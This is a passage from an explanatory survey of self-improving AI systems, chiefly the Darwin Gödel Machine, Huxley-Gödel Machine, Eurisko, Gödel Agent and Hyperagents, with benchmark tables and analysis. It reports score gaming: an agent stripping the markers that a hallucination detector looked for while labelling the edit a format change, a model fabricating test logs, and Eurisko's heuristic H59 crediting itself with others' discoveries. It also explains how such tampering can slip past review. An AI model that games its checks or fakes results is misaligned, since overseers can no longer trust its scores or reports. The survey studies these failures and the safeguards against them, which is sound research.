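| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 35% | 26% |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.134 | 48% | 48% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 17% | 26% |

Agent B is the most likely parent under both rules because A has already had four children. The adaptive midpoint mainly raises C's chance of selection, making it equal to A's even though C solves less than half as many tasks.

The choice of midpoint matters more as agents improve. Well below 0.5, the sigmoid is nearly exponential, so scoring 0.1 higher multiplies an agent's weight by about 2.7. Well above 0.5 it is almost flat, so scores of 0.80 and 0.90 give values of 0.95 and 0.98. A DGM whose agents scored that high would choose between them almost entirely by their number of children. Agents in the 2025 runs never scored that high, and the adaptive midpoint avoids the problem by rising with the best scores.

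### Results from 2025

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark, with one new agent per iteration. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the self-edits in both experiments and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

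The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, about seven points more than on the full benchmark. Such a drop is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench figure was not checked against the full benchmark, so it may also be somewhat too high.

The DGM's improvements are the sort a human engineer might make. It changed its editing tool so that it could view selected lines and replace a particular string. It also added steps to make several attempts at a task, have a model choose the best one, and take earlier attempts into account. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only improved versions would have cut off that lineage.

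Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one ablation, the original agent made every edit, so the meta agent never improved. In another, there was no archive, and the loop always modified the latest working version. They also tried a greedy rule that always picked the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
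|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy parent selection | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain. Switching to greedy selection hurt performance about as much as freezing the meta agent, so the human-written rules that the system could not edit contributed at least as much as its ability to rewrite itself. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so gaps of eight or ten points are probably real. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the first two ablations cost about $10,000 each, less than half the cost of a full SWE-bench run.

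The evidence that the improvements generalize is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. That agent also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. But the best Polyglot agent beat its starting agent by only about one point with either Claude model (36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Zhang and colleagues count this as generalization too, but a difference that small could easily be noise. Much of the Polyglot run probably went into working around o3-mini's weaknesses.

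Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of the best ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on its problems. The best score had reached 80.9% by then. OpenAI also reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. The DGM's evaluator came from this benchmark, so it probably marked some good repairs as failures, and the DGM could not correct the evaluator.

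### The agent that removed the markers

Scores could still be misleading even though the system could not change its evaluator. The best-known example began as an attempt to make the agents more truthful. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and plausible output as plain text instead of calling a tool. In one case it produced a log of six tests passing in 0.001 seconds and explained why they ran so fast, although no test had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an article from a company that took part in the research, explains that such logs became part of the agent's context, so the agent then treated its changes as tested.

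Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new fitness criterion that rewarded agents for not inventing tool use. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second point if it also used tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the tasks, up to 2.0.

The detector relied on special markers that the agent's code put around the record of each real tool call, where the model could see them. A model that imitated such a record would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text indicated an invented tool call. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

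Two agents did well. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67, consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved how tool calls were logged and tried several remedies, such as deleting the invented text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial but honest solution. Deleting the text hides the symptom, but it also keeps false results out of the agent's context, where they would do harm.

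Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. The edit that produced this score replaced the marked entries with a format that listed each tool's name, input and result but left out the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, and the detector had none to find. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the agent had not solved the underlying problem.

By the definitions used here, this is evaluator tampering, because the edit changed the code that recorded the results. The scoring function, gate, archive and selection rule were all still as people had written them. But the code that wrote the markers was in the agent's main file, which the agent could edit, so the scoring function relied on a record that the agent could change. A clean copy of the scoring function would have given the same perfect score. Recording tool calls outside the agent, for example in the sandbox that runs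 it, would have closed this gap.

People found the problem because the archive records every change and the version it came from. Sakana AI says this record made the cheating easy to catch, but that more work is needed to prevent it. It also reports that the markers disappeared in "some cases", so agent 114 may not have been the only one. A perfect score after two edits is suspicious, but a tampered agent whose score rose from 1.3 to 1.5 might have gone unnoticed. The edit itself would not have stood out either, since it looks like routine tidying and a comment in the code calls it a format change.

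Hiding the detector's code from the agents seems to have helped somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code, although they don't say by how much. Agent 114 gamed the score without seeing the code. Wang, Zhang and Shao have since audited DGM runs for tampering.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: a loop improved by people

The DGM favours high-scoring agents as parents on the assumption that good coders are good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found little support for it. After a search had finished, they compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the DGM, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 would be perfect prediction. *Beneath the Surface* found a similar weakness when it compared agents with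 their immediate children.

There are good reasons for the correlation to be weak. An agent's score measures how well it repairs other people's software, whereas its descendants' scores depend on how well the agent and its descendants rewrite coding agents. The score is also noisy because it comes from a few dozen tasks. In principle, the Gödel machine would have accounted for descendants correctly, because its target theorem includes the value of all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. The DGM's selection formula depends only on the agent as it is now.

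Wang and colleagues call an agent's potential for producing good descendants its metaproductivity. They measure it over a clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. In simplified notation, the clade metaproductivity of agent a is

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], with a′ ranging over the clade of a at the end of the search

U(a′) is the average success rate of agent a′ on the tasks, so CMP is the expected score of the best agent that the line will eventually produce. Nobody can know this during the search. Wang and colleagues estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

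estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agents P and Q have each attempted 20 tasks and have two children, which have also attempted 20 tasks each:

| Agent | Own successes | Children's successes | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 of 20 | 8 and 7 of 20 | 27 / 60 = 0.45 |
| Q | 9 of 20 | 13 and 14 of 20 | 36 / 60 = 0.60 |

P scores higher than Q, and the DGM's formula would make it about twice as likely to become the next parent. But P's children score lower than P, while Q's score higher than Q. The pooled estimate, which uses 60 results instead of 20, is higher for Q.

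The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) does not simply take the agent with the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of balancing promising options against uncertain ones. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta( τ(1 + successes), τ(1 + failures) )

and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The draws centre close to the clade's success rate and spread less widely when there are more results. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which makes the choice less and less random. At the start of a search, Q would beat P in about 95% of draws.

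The HGM also separates making agents from testing them. The DGM runs a batch of tests on each new child straight away, even if it keeps failing. The HGM decides at each step whether to create a new agent or give an existing one a single extra task, and it adds an agent only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents. CMP is defined by the best descendant but estimated with a pooled average. Agents that do well receive more tests, which pulls that average towards the best members of a clade.

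Wang and colleagues proved that a system with access to the true CMP could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. It gives a reason to aim for CMP, but it doesn't show how close the pooled estimate is to the true value.

The evidence on that question is encouraging but uneven. Wang and colleagues left out the results most closely tied to the target and found correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot between the estimate and the best descendant's score, giving more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the DGM's scores.

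They then compared the HGM with the DGM and SICA, a self-improving coding agent that always modifies its best version so far. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as the first fully self-referential coding agent. All three systems began with the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests, but SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench and stopped early. The models were newer than those in the original DGM experiments.

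| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM leads the DGM by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench, too few to show that its agents are better. The reduction in computing time is much clearer, although some of it comes from running many tests and edits in parallel rather than from the new selection rule.

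A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the improved agent solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for its starting version. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system, solved 39.6% with the same model. Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level design, which seems fair for these tasks.

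One HGM agent rewrote itself to carry out several rounds of self-modification within a single step of the loop, but it still could not change the rules for scoring the result and choosing the next parent. People had found a weakness in the DGM's selection rule and written a better one, so at least some improvements to the loop do not require the system to control it.

Pooling results makes a tampered score more damaging. In the DGM, agent 114's false score would raise only its own chance of selection, whereas in the HGM its false successes would also count towards all its ancestors. Any descendants that inherited the edit would add more false successes.

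## Eurisko and Gödel Agent: programs that can edit nearly all their own code

Eurisko and Gödel Agent can edit almost everything they run on, including the code that decides which changes to keep. Agents in the DGM and the HGM, by contrast, rewrite themselves inside a loop that they cannot change. Eurisko, from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as data that other rules could edit. Gödel Agent, from 2024, uses a language model to replace its own functions while they are running.

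### Heuristics as editable objects

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built Eurisko to discover heuristics, or rules of thumb, as well as concepts. His earlier program AM invented mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of Lisp code, guided by 243 heuristics. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), AM stalled when it reached new areas of mathematics because it could not discover heuristics suited to them.

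Eurisko stores each concept as a unit, a record divided into named slots. The unit for set union, for example, has a slot that lists the classes it belongs to and another, called Worth, that holds the number 650. Heuristics are also units, so any heuristic that edits units can edit other heuristics or itself. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules, but Eurisko later defined one. It kept the distinction because running a heuristic on other heuristics usually took much longer than running it on ordinary concepts.

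At first, nearly every edit to a heuristic made it useless. Each heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, often with more than a page of Lisp in each, and a blind change to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat split the code into many smaller slots. One held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, another held a more careful test of whether it did, and others held particular kinds of action, such as proposing a conjecture. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, many more edits produced useful heuristics. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot, and defined about one for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded that the way a discovery program represents its knowledge is crucial to what it can find. Lenat designed much of Eurisko's representation himself.

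Units also carry ratings from 0 to 1,000. The Worth slot rates the thing a unit describes, so the 650 rates the operation of set union. A separate slot, MyWorth, rates how useful the unit itself has been to Eurisko, based on factors such as how much computing time it has wasted and how many modifications of it have turned out well. One unit's MyWorth dropped from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies to it and found little. When several heuristics might help with a task, Eurisko favors, other things being equal, those that run faster, apply more specifically or have a higher Worth.

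### How heuristics rewrote heuristics

In one example Lenat describes, Eurisko had used a heuristic called H12 many times. Another heuristic called for generalizing anything with a long record of success, so Eurisko added the task of generalizing H12 to its agenda, and several heuristics generated ways to do it. One created H12′ by changing the AND between the conditions in H12's quick relevance test to OR. H12′ passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to apply no more often than H12 and saved no time, so Eurisko deleted it.

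Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a condition, another was never to generalize the quick relevance test, and a third was never to change the main connective in a slot. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded in detail how they performed. It eventually kept the first one and a variant of the second.

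This process included a kind of acceptance gate, since a new heuristic needed a good record to stay in use. But the program could edit the code that kept and acted on those records, just as it could edit everything else.

Eurisko could also edit its main loop, the selection procedure that picks a topic, then a task within that topic, then a heuristic to apply, and reviews the outcome at each level. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) includes control procedures among the things that Eurisko could generate and adopt. Lenat had made the loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but two years after Greiner's paper he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. The editable loop did have other benefits, such as helping Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect endless loops.

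Eurisko's edits to the rest of its code were little more successful. About half of its functions had units describing them. In one experiment, it went through its code and replaced Lisp's general equality test with a faster but stricter one. Most of these replacements introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. It also found a way to identify Lisp's basic symbols, known as atoms, and then damaged its own environment by overwriting data attached to them. Lenat compares a large program to an unstable equilibrium of thousands of pieces, in which a random change is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement.

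### The heuristic that credited itself

H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see at first what made it so valuable. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Suppose five heuristics each produce one good conjecture overnight and H59 produces none. An accurate record would credit each of the five with one discovery. But H59 adds itself to the record as a co-discoverer of all five, so it appears to be the most productive heuristic in the system.

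This is evaluator tampering at the recording stage. The code that turned discoveries into worth worked correctly, but H59 gave it false records. Agent 114 in the DGM did the reverse by removing the markers that would have counted against it. H59 could succeed without any understanding of the scoring system, because Eurisko favoured heuristics with a high worth however they got it.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have edited any safeguard he added. So he eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. He doesn't say exactly what it contained or whether self-crediting heuristics appeared again. The locked core program in *Infinity Machine* applies the same principle of protecting some code from the system's own edits.

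A second, potentially more damaging fault arose during what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment. Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It happened to delete this heuristic among the first, which stopped the deletions. If it had started with the others, it could have lost much of what it had found.

Eurisko also had outside help in judging its work. In one application that took 1,300 hours of computing, Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60% of the outcome. Ren and colleagues, citing a 1987 work by Schmidhuber, write that the practical success of systems like Eurisko depended heavily on the user as an external evaluator. That seems right, and it makes Eurisko's successes weak evidence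 that a program can judge its own changes.

Lenat kept the source code to himself, so for decades outsiders could not check his account against the program. The code turned up in an archive of Stanford files in November 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (2023). A public copy of the code, seveno4's *EURISKO*, now runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat used.

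### How Gödel Agent replaces its own code

Gödel Agent does not need Eurisko's small slots, because a language model can write sensible edits to whole functions. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, took inspiration from Schmidhuber's machine but dropped its requirement of proof. They wanted to remove the human-written procedure that limits how other agents improve. In those agents, a fixed algorithm I updates the policy π, which is the code that attempts the tasks, in response to a score r:

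πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

In Gödel Agent, the algorithm updates itself as well:

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g), with rₜ = U(E, πₜ)

Here g is the stated goal and U is the feedback function, which scores the policy in the environment E, such as a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The policy π is the task agent and I is the meta agent. People write the first version of each, and a typical round then goes like this:

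1. The agent reads its own code from the memory of the running Python program, including the functions that do the reading and editing.
2. It runs its current policy on a set of validation questions and sees the score, along with examples of poor answers.
3. The language model analyses the results and writes new code for the policy, the improving function or both.
4. The program puts the new functions in place of the old ones in memory, a technique called monkey patching.
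5. The improving function calls itself, which starts the next round.

The language model chooses the order of these actions and can add new ones.

The fifth step lets the agent replace the improving function while it is running. The current call finishes with the old code, but Python looks up a function by name at each call, so when the improving function calls itself, it starts the newest version. In some runs, the agent used this to give the improving function more detailed error reports, better logs and the ability to try several optimizations in parallel.

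### What stayed fixed and how changes got in

The published algorithm never updates the base language model, the tasks, the feedback function or the stated goal. Yin and colleagues leave the agent's fine-tuning of its own model to future work.

It is less clear whether the other three were out of the agent's reach. According to its prompt, the agent has "unrestricted access to modify logic, run code, and manipulate the environment", and all functions are in one module. These include the action that requests an evaluation. Yin and colleagues describe no lock on that action or on the text of the goal, so an edit could presumably have changed the score the agent saw. They do recommend sandboxes and clear limits on self-modification to reduce the risks.

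The algorithm has no acceptance gate beyond the agent's own judgment. Its update step installs new code without comparing scores, so code that runs but gives wrong answers is still accepted. If an action causes an error, the program abandons the current sequence of actions and passes the error message to the next round. The agent can test the new policy afterwards, and the prompt advises it to return to the original state if a bug persists and to try other methods if the score doesn't improve, but all of this is left to the language model. The outer loop has no archive, so each round starts from whatever version is in memory.

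One run on MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in several languages, shows what code the agent can end up with this way. In the sixth round, its policy did not call a language model. It picked out the numbers in a problem, added them all up if the text contained "sum" or "total", and returned 0 if it found none of its English keywords. Given a problem in which Ann has a total of 12 apples and gives away 5, it would answer 17. By the twentieth round the policy was calling a language model again, and a comment in its code contained the meaningless phrase "rabbit-proof syntax tactline". Yin and colleagues present both versions as examples of novel policies and don't give a score for either.

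### Experiments with 2024 models

Yin and colleagues tested Gödel Agent on MGSM and three other benchmarks: DROP for reading comprehension, MMLU for knowledge across many subjects and GPQA for graduate-level science. The first policy was always chain of thought, which means prompting a model to reason step by step. The agent ran six independent times on each benchmark, for at most 30 rounds per run. It could check its policies on 128 validation questions, or 32 for GPQA. The final test used 800 other questions, or 166 for GPQA. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the edits, and in the constrained setting the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions.

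The baselines were seven human-designed methods and Meta Agent Search, in which a language model writes new agents under a fixed search procedure. The baseline scores come from the earlier paper on Meta Agent Search. The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| System | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
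|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 64.2 | 28.0 | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Best human-designed method on each benchmark | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Gödel Agent, constrained | 80.9 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 34.9 |
| Gödel Agent, unconstrained | 90.5 | 90.6 | 87.9 | 55.7 |

In the constrained setting, Gödel Agent's only large lead over Meta Agent Search is 11 points on MGSM. The small lead on DROP may be real, but the differences on MMLU and GPQA are well within the margins of error of about three points. The best MGSM policy prompted GPT-3.5 to verify each step and give a whole number, sampled five answers and took the most common one. A baseline that also takes the most common of several answers scored only 28.2%, so voting alone cannot explain the gain, and the instructions probably helped.

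The agent's prompt included several suggested methods, such as debates between models, stepping back to general principles, and assigning roles, so the agent did not have to invent them all. These three are among the human-designed baselines. The agent still had to turn such ideas into working code and decide which to keep.

The unconstrained scores are much higher, mainly because the agent began calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o, to help with the questions. This is not tampering, since the answers really were better, but the improvement came largely from those models. Keeping the base model fixed therefore does little to constrain a program that can call another one.

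Yin and colleagues estimate that a full 30-round process across the four benchmarks cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. They attribute the saving to the agent's ability to change direction as feedback arrives. Most of the remaining cost came from the agent's growing record of its own history, which the language model has to reread.

The Gödel Agent paper also reports 100 trials on MGSM that measured how often self-modification went wrong. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of the trials, 4% stopped unexpectedly, and 14% ended with a policy worse than the first one. The unexpected stops typically happened when the agent broke the function it used to improve itself and so could not repair it. In the DGM, a broken child does less harm because its parent stays in the archive.

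Some of the human-written support was important. Removing the error handling lowered the constrained MGSM score from 64.2% to 49.4%, and removing the option to think before acting lowered it to 50.8%. The score was 57.1% without the ready-made tool for running code and 60.4% without the one for calling language models. These tools mattered less because the agent could write its own.

A case study shows the advantage of being able to rewrite everything. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In one run, the agent failed six times to improve a policy based on a language model, then replaced it with an ordinary search through the possible combinations and solved every puzzle. But agents that started from weak prompts did no better than Tree of Thought, a human-designed method that explores several lines of reasoning. Yin and colleagues think agents would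 need better language models to surpass the best existing algorithms.

None of these experiments isolates the benefit of rewriting the improver. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the DGM with a frozen meta agent, but Yin and colleagues did not test a version of their agent that could edit only its policy, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain. The failure rates were also measured with models from 2024. A current model would probably write fewer broken edits, and it would also be better at finding the code that reports its score.

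### Leaving acceptance to the program

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, rewrites its improver under a fixed utility function. The improver is a short program that takes another program and a utility function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest utility. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve. An improver's utility is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks. In Gödel Agent, by contrast, the feedback function U(E, π) scores only the policy, so changes to the improver get no score. The agent has to infer whether a change helped from later policies, which also depend on many other edits.

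Eurisko's scores became false when it judged its own changes, whereas Gödel Agent's recorded failures are bad edits that it did not undo. Yin and colleagues report no score tampering, although they don't describe looking for any. There are two reasons to expect less tampering than in Eurisko. First, Eurisko gave each heuristic its own worth, so a heuristic that credited itself gained an advantage over its rivals, but Gödel Agent keeps only one version at a time. Second, a run of 30 rounds leaves little time for such an edit to appear. However, the language model has an explicit goal of improving its performance, and it receives a score that it may be able to edit.

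A separate program could have saved the first policy, compared it with the last one on the validation questions, and restored it in most of the 14% of trials that ended worse. The agent could still have edited its code freely during the run. Rejecting every edit that lowered the score would be more restrictive. Of the 92 trials with a temporary drop, at least 78 ended no worse than they began, and some may have needed the drop to reach a better policy. With either check, the agent must be unable to edit the saved policy or the scoring code, for the same reason that Lenat had to protect part of Eurisko from its own heuristics.

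## Hyperagents and EvoX: systems that rewrite how parents are chosen

Gödel Agent keeps only one version of itself at a time, so it never has to choose a parent. Hyperagents keeps the DGM's archive of versions but lets the system edit more of the procedure that produces new ones. In its main experiments, people still wrote the rule for choosing parents. A smaller experiment let the system rewrite that rule, with modest results. EvoX, which searches for solutions to optimization problems, replaces its selection rule when progress stalls, and its reported results look much better.

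### One program with two agents

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can edit both. The DGM used one coding agent for both jobs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes sense only when the task is coding. An agent that learns to write better poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes a single call to a language model and returns the answer. Its meta agent has one tool for shell commands and another for editing files, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left. The DGM used a separate model, o1, to diagnose failures, but a hyperagent's meta agent has to do this itself.

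When a hyperagent becomes a parent, its own meta agent writes the modified copy, but the evaluator scores only the task agent. An improvement to the meta agent therefore shows up only in the scores of later versions.

The system can edit almost all the code of both agents, but not the evaluator, task data, language model or number of rounds. It can also change the number and order of its calls to the language model, within a time limit for each round.

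Because a hyperagent can control the number of calls, two runs of 100 rounds can use quite different amounts of computing, and Zhang and colleagues compared systems by rounds. They also note that a hyperagent could run a small evolutionary search inside a single round, trying several edits and submitting the best. Even a hyperagent that cannot edit the outer loop could therefore choose between candidates by its own selection rule.

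### What the editable meta agent added

Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times on two tasks at once. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The training task was to walk forward, and the final test was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the self-edits. The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

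| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM customized by hand for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a frozen meta agent on both tasks. Its lead over the hand-customized DGM was not statistically significant on either.

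As with the DGM, much of the gain on paper review came from learning to answer in the required format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so a guess in the required format scores about 0.5. The frozen meta agent usually failed to reach even that score.

A transfer test gives better evidence that the meta agents themselves improved. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed and measured how much it could improve a task agent in 50 rounds. The median gain was 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent, 0.100 with only the evolved task agent and 0.0 with neither. The starting agent had again scored zero because its answers were unreadable, so part of the evolved meta agent's advantage is probably knowing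 how to fix that problem.

The evolved meta agents added a log of scores across versions, a memory file for lessons from earlier rounds, and a check for lopsided predictions. After the check flagged the agent that accepted nearly every paper, a later edit raised that agent's accuracy to 63%.

### Letting the system rewrite parent selection

The smaller experiment used the same two tasks and compared three ways of choosing parents. The first was random selection throughout. The second started with random selection but let the hyperagent rewrite the rule. The third was the hand-written rule from the main experiments, which favours agents with high scores and few children. Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times and averaged the test scores from the two tasks. The starting agent scored 0.030.

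| Parent selection | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Starts random, system can rewrite it | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

Letting the system rewrite its parent-selection rule closed about 60% of the gap between random selection and the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was so small that a significant result was unlikely. With five pairs of runs, the test that Zhang and colleagues used can give a p-value below 0.05 only if one method wins every pair.

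With only five runs, a bootstrap interval for the median in practice stretches from the worst run to the best. The median for the hand-written rule is above the best scores for the editable rule and random selection, so at least three of its five runs beat every run of the other two kinds. At least three runs with an editable rule beat every random run. But the worst run with each of these rules scored below every random run. Random selection seems to give steady, mediocre results, while the more selective rules usually do better and occasionally do worse.

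The released HyperAgents code has the option to edit parent selection off by default, according to its *generate loop* documentation page. When a user turns it on, the selection code runs in an isolated container instead of directly on the host computer.

### The rules it wrote

In every run, the meta agent replaced random selection within the first few rounds with a version of the upper confidence bound, or UCB. This is a textbook method for choosing among options of uncertain value, such as slot machines. It adds a bonus to options that have had few trials. For parent selection the formula was

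priority = normalized score + c × √( ln(N + 1) / (n + 1) )

Here n is the number of children the agent has, N is the total number across all agents, and c is the exploration weight, which sets how much the bonus counts. The standard method selects the option with the highest priority.

The three agents from the earlier example of the DGM's formula show how much depends on c. Suppose the normalized score is 1 for the best agent, 0 for the worst, and scaled linearly between them for the rest.

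| Agent | Score | Children | Priority, c = 0.5 | Priority, c = 1 | Priority, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 2.56 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 2.68 |

Agent A wins with a small exploration weight, B wins narrowly with a medium one and C wins with a large one.

The meta agent also wrote rules based on softmax sampling, which picks each parent with probability proportional to exp(score / T). A lower temperature T favours high scores more strongly. Agents A, B and C have chances of about 71%, 26% and 4% when T is 0.1, and about 42%, 35% and 23% when T is 0.5. Some later rules adjusted the temperature to the size of the archive or to recent progress.

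Several runs added a stagnation check, which multiplied the exploration weight by 1.4 when the variance of the scores fell below 0.01. Low variance is a poor sign of stagnation if the check covers the whole archive. An archive split evenly between agents that score 0 and agents that score 0.5 has a variance of 0.0625, so the check would not trigger even if the best score had stopped improving. Failed agents are common in these runs because an agent that fails a short first test on either task gets zero for all the tasks it did not attempt.

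The most elaborate rules added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents to the UCB formula, then multiplied the total by a bonus for top performers. Zhang and colleagues think this complexity and the resulting sensitivity explain why the evolved rules did not beat the hand-written one. That seems plausible, especially as the simpler evolved rules contain little that the hand-written rule lacks. The hand-written rule's sigmoid behaves almost exactly like a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 for low-scoring agents, and its division by the number of children has much the same effect as the UCB bonus.

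### The newest agent chooses the parents

There is another possible reason for the result, in the way the experiment passes selection rules on. Each round goes as follows:

1. The loop finds the agent that most recently joined the archive.
2. That agent's selection code chooses the parents from the whole archive.
3. Each parent writes a modified copy of itself, which may include changes to its selection code.
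4. The evaluator scores the copy on paper review and robotics.
5. If the copy works, it joins the archive and becomes the newest agent.

Suppose agent 20 has an excellent selection rule, and the rule picks agent 6, an early agent that still selects parents at random. The child, agent 21, is an edited copy of agent 6. As the newest agent, it chooses the next parents, and unless the edits replaced its selection code, it chooses them at random. Agent 20's rule is then used for only one round. Agent 20's score also doesn't rise if agent 21 turns out well, because that score depends only on how well agent 20 reviews papers and writes reward functions.

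The loop therefore selects among agents but not among their rules for choosing parents. The newest agent's rule takes effect whether it is good or bad, and having a good rule does not make an agent more likely to have descendants.

A rule can still affect its own survival by choosing parents that contain the same code. The bonus for recent agents would have this effect, since recent agents are more likely to share the current rule. Nothing suggests that the meta agent added the bonus for this reason, but it means the procedure favours rules that keep choosing agents with the same code, whether or not those agents make good parents.

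The meta agent can partly compensate by reading the archive and the scores, identifying a rule that seems to be working badly and writing a better one. Any improvement then depends on the language model's judgment and on what it has already learned about search algorithms. This fits the results, in which every run quickly arrived at a textbook method but the runs then failed to settle on a strong rule.

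*Predict Before You Modify* describes an extension of Hyperagents that does select one of its editable parts by measured performance. The extension adds a forecaster, a program that predicts how a proposed edit will change the results on each task. The meta agent rewrites the forecaster every few rounds, but the old version stays in use while the system collects new results. The new version replaces it only if it would have predicted those results better. The rewritten forecaster had the lower prediction error in 19 of 28 such comparisons.

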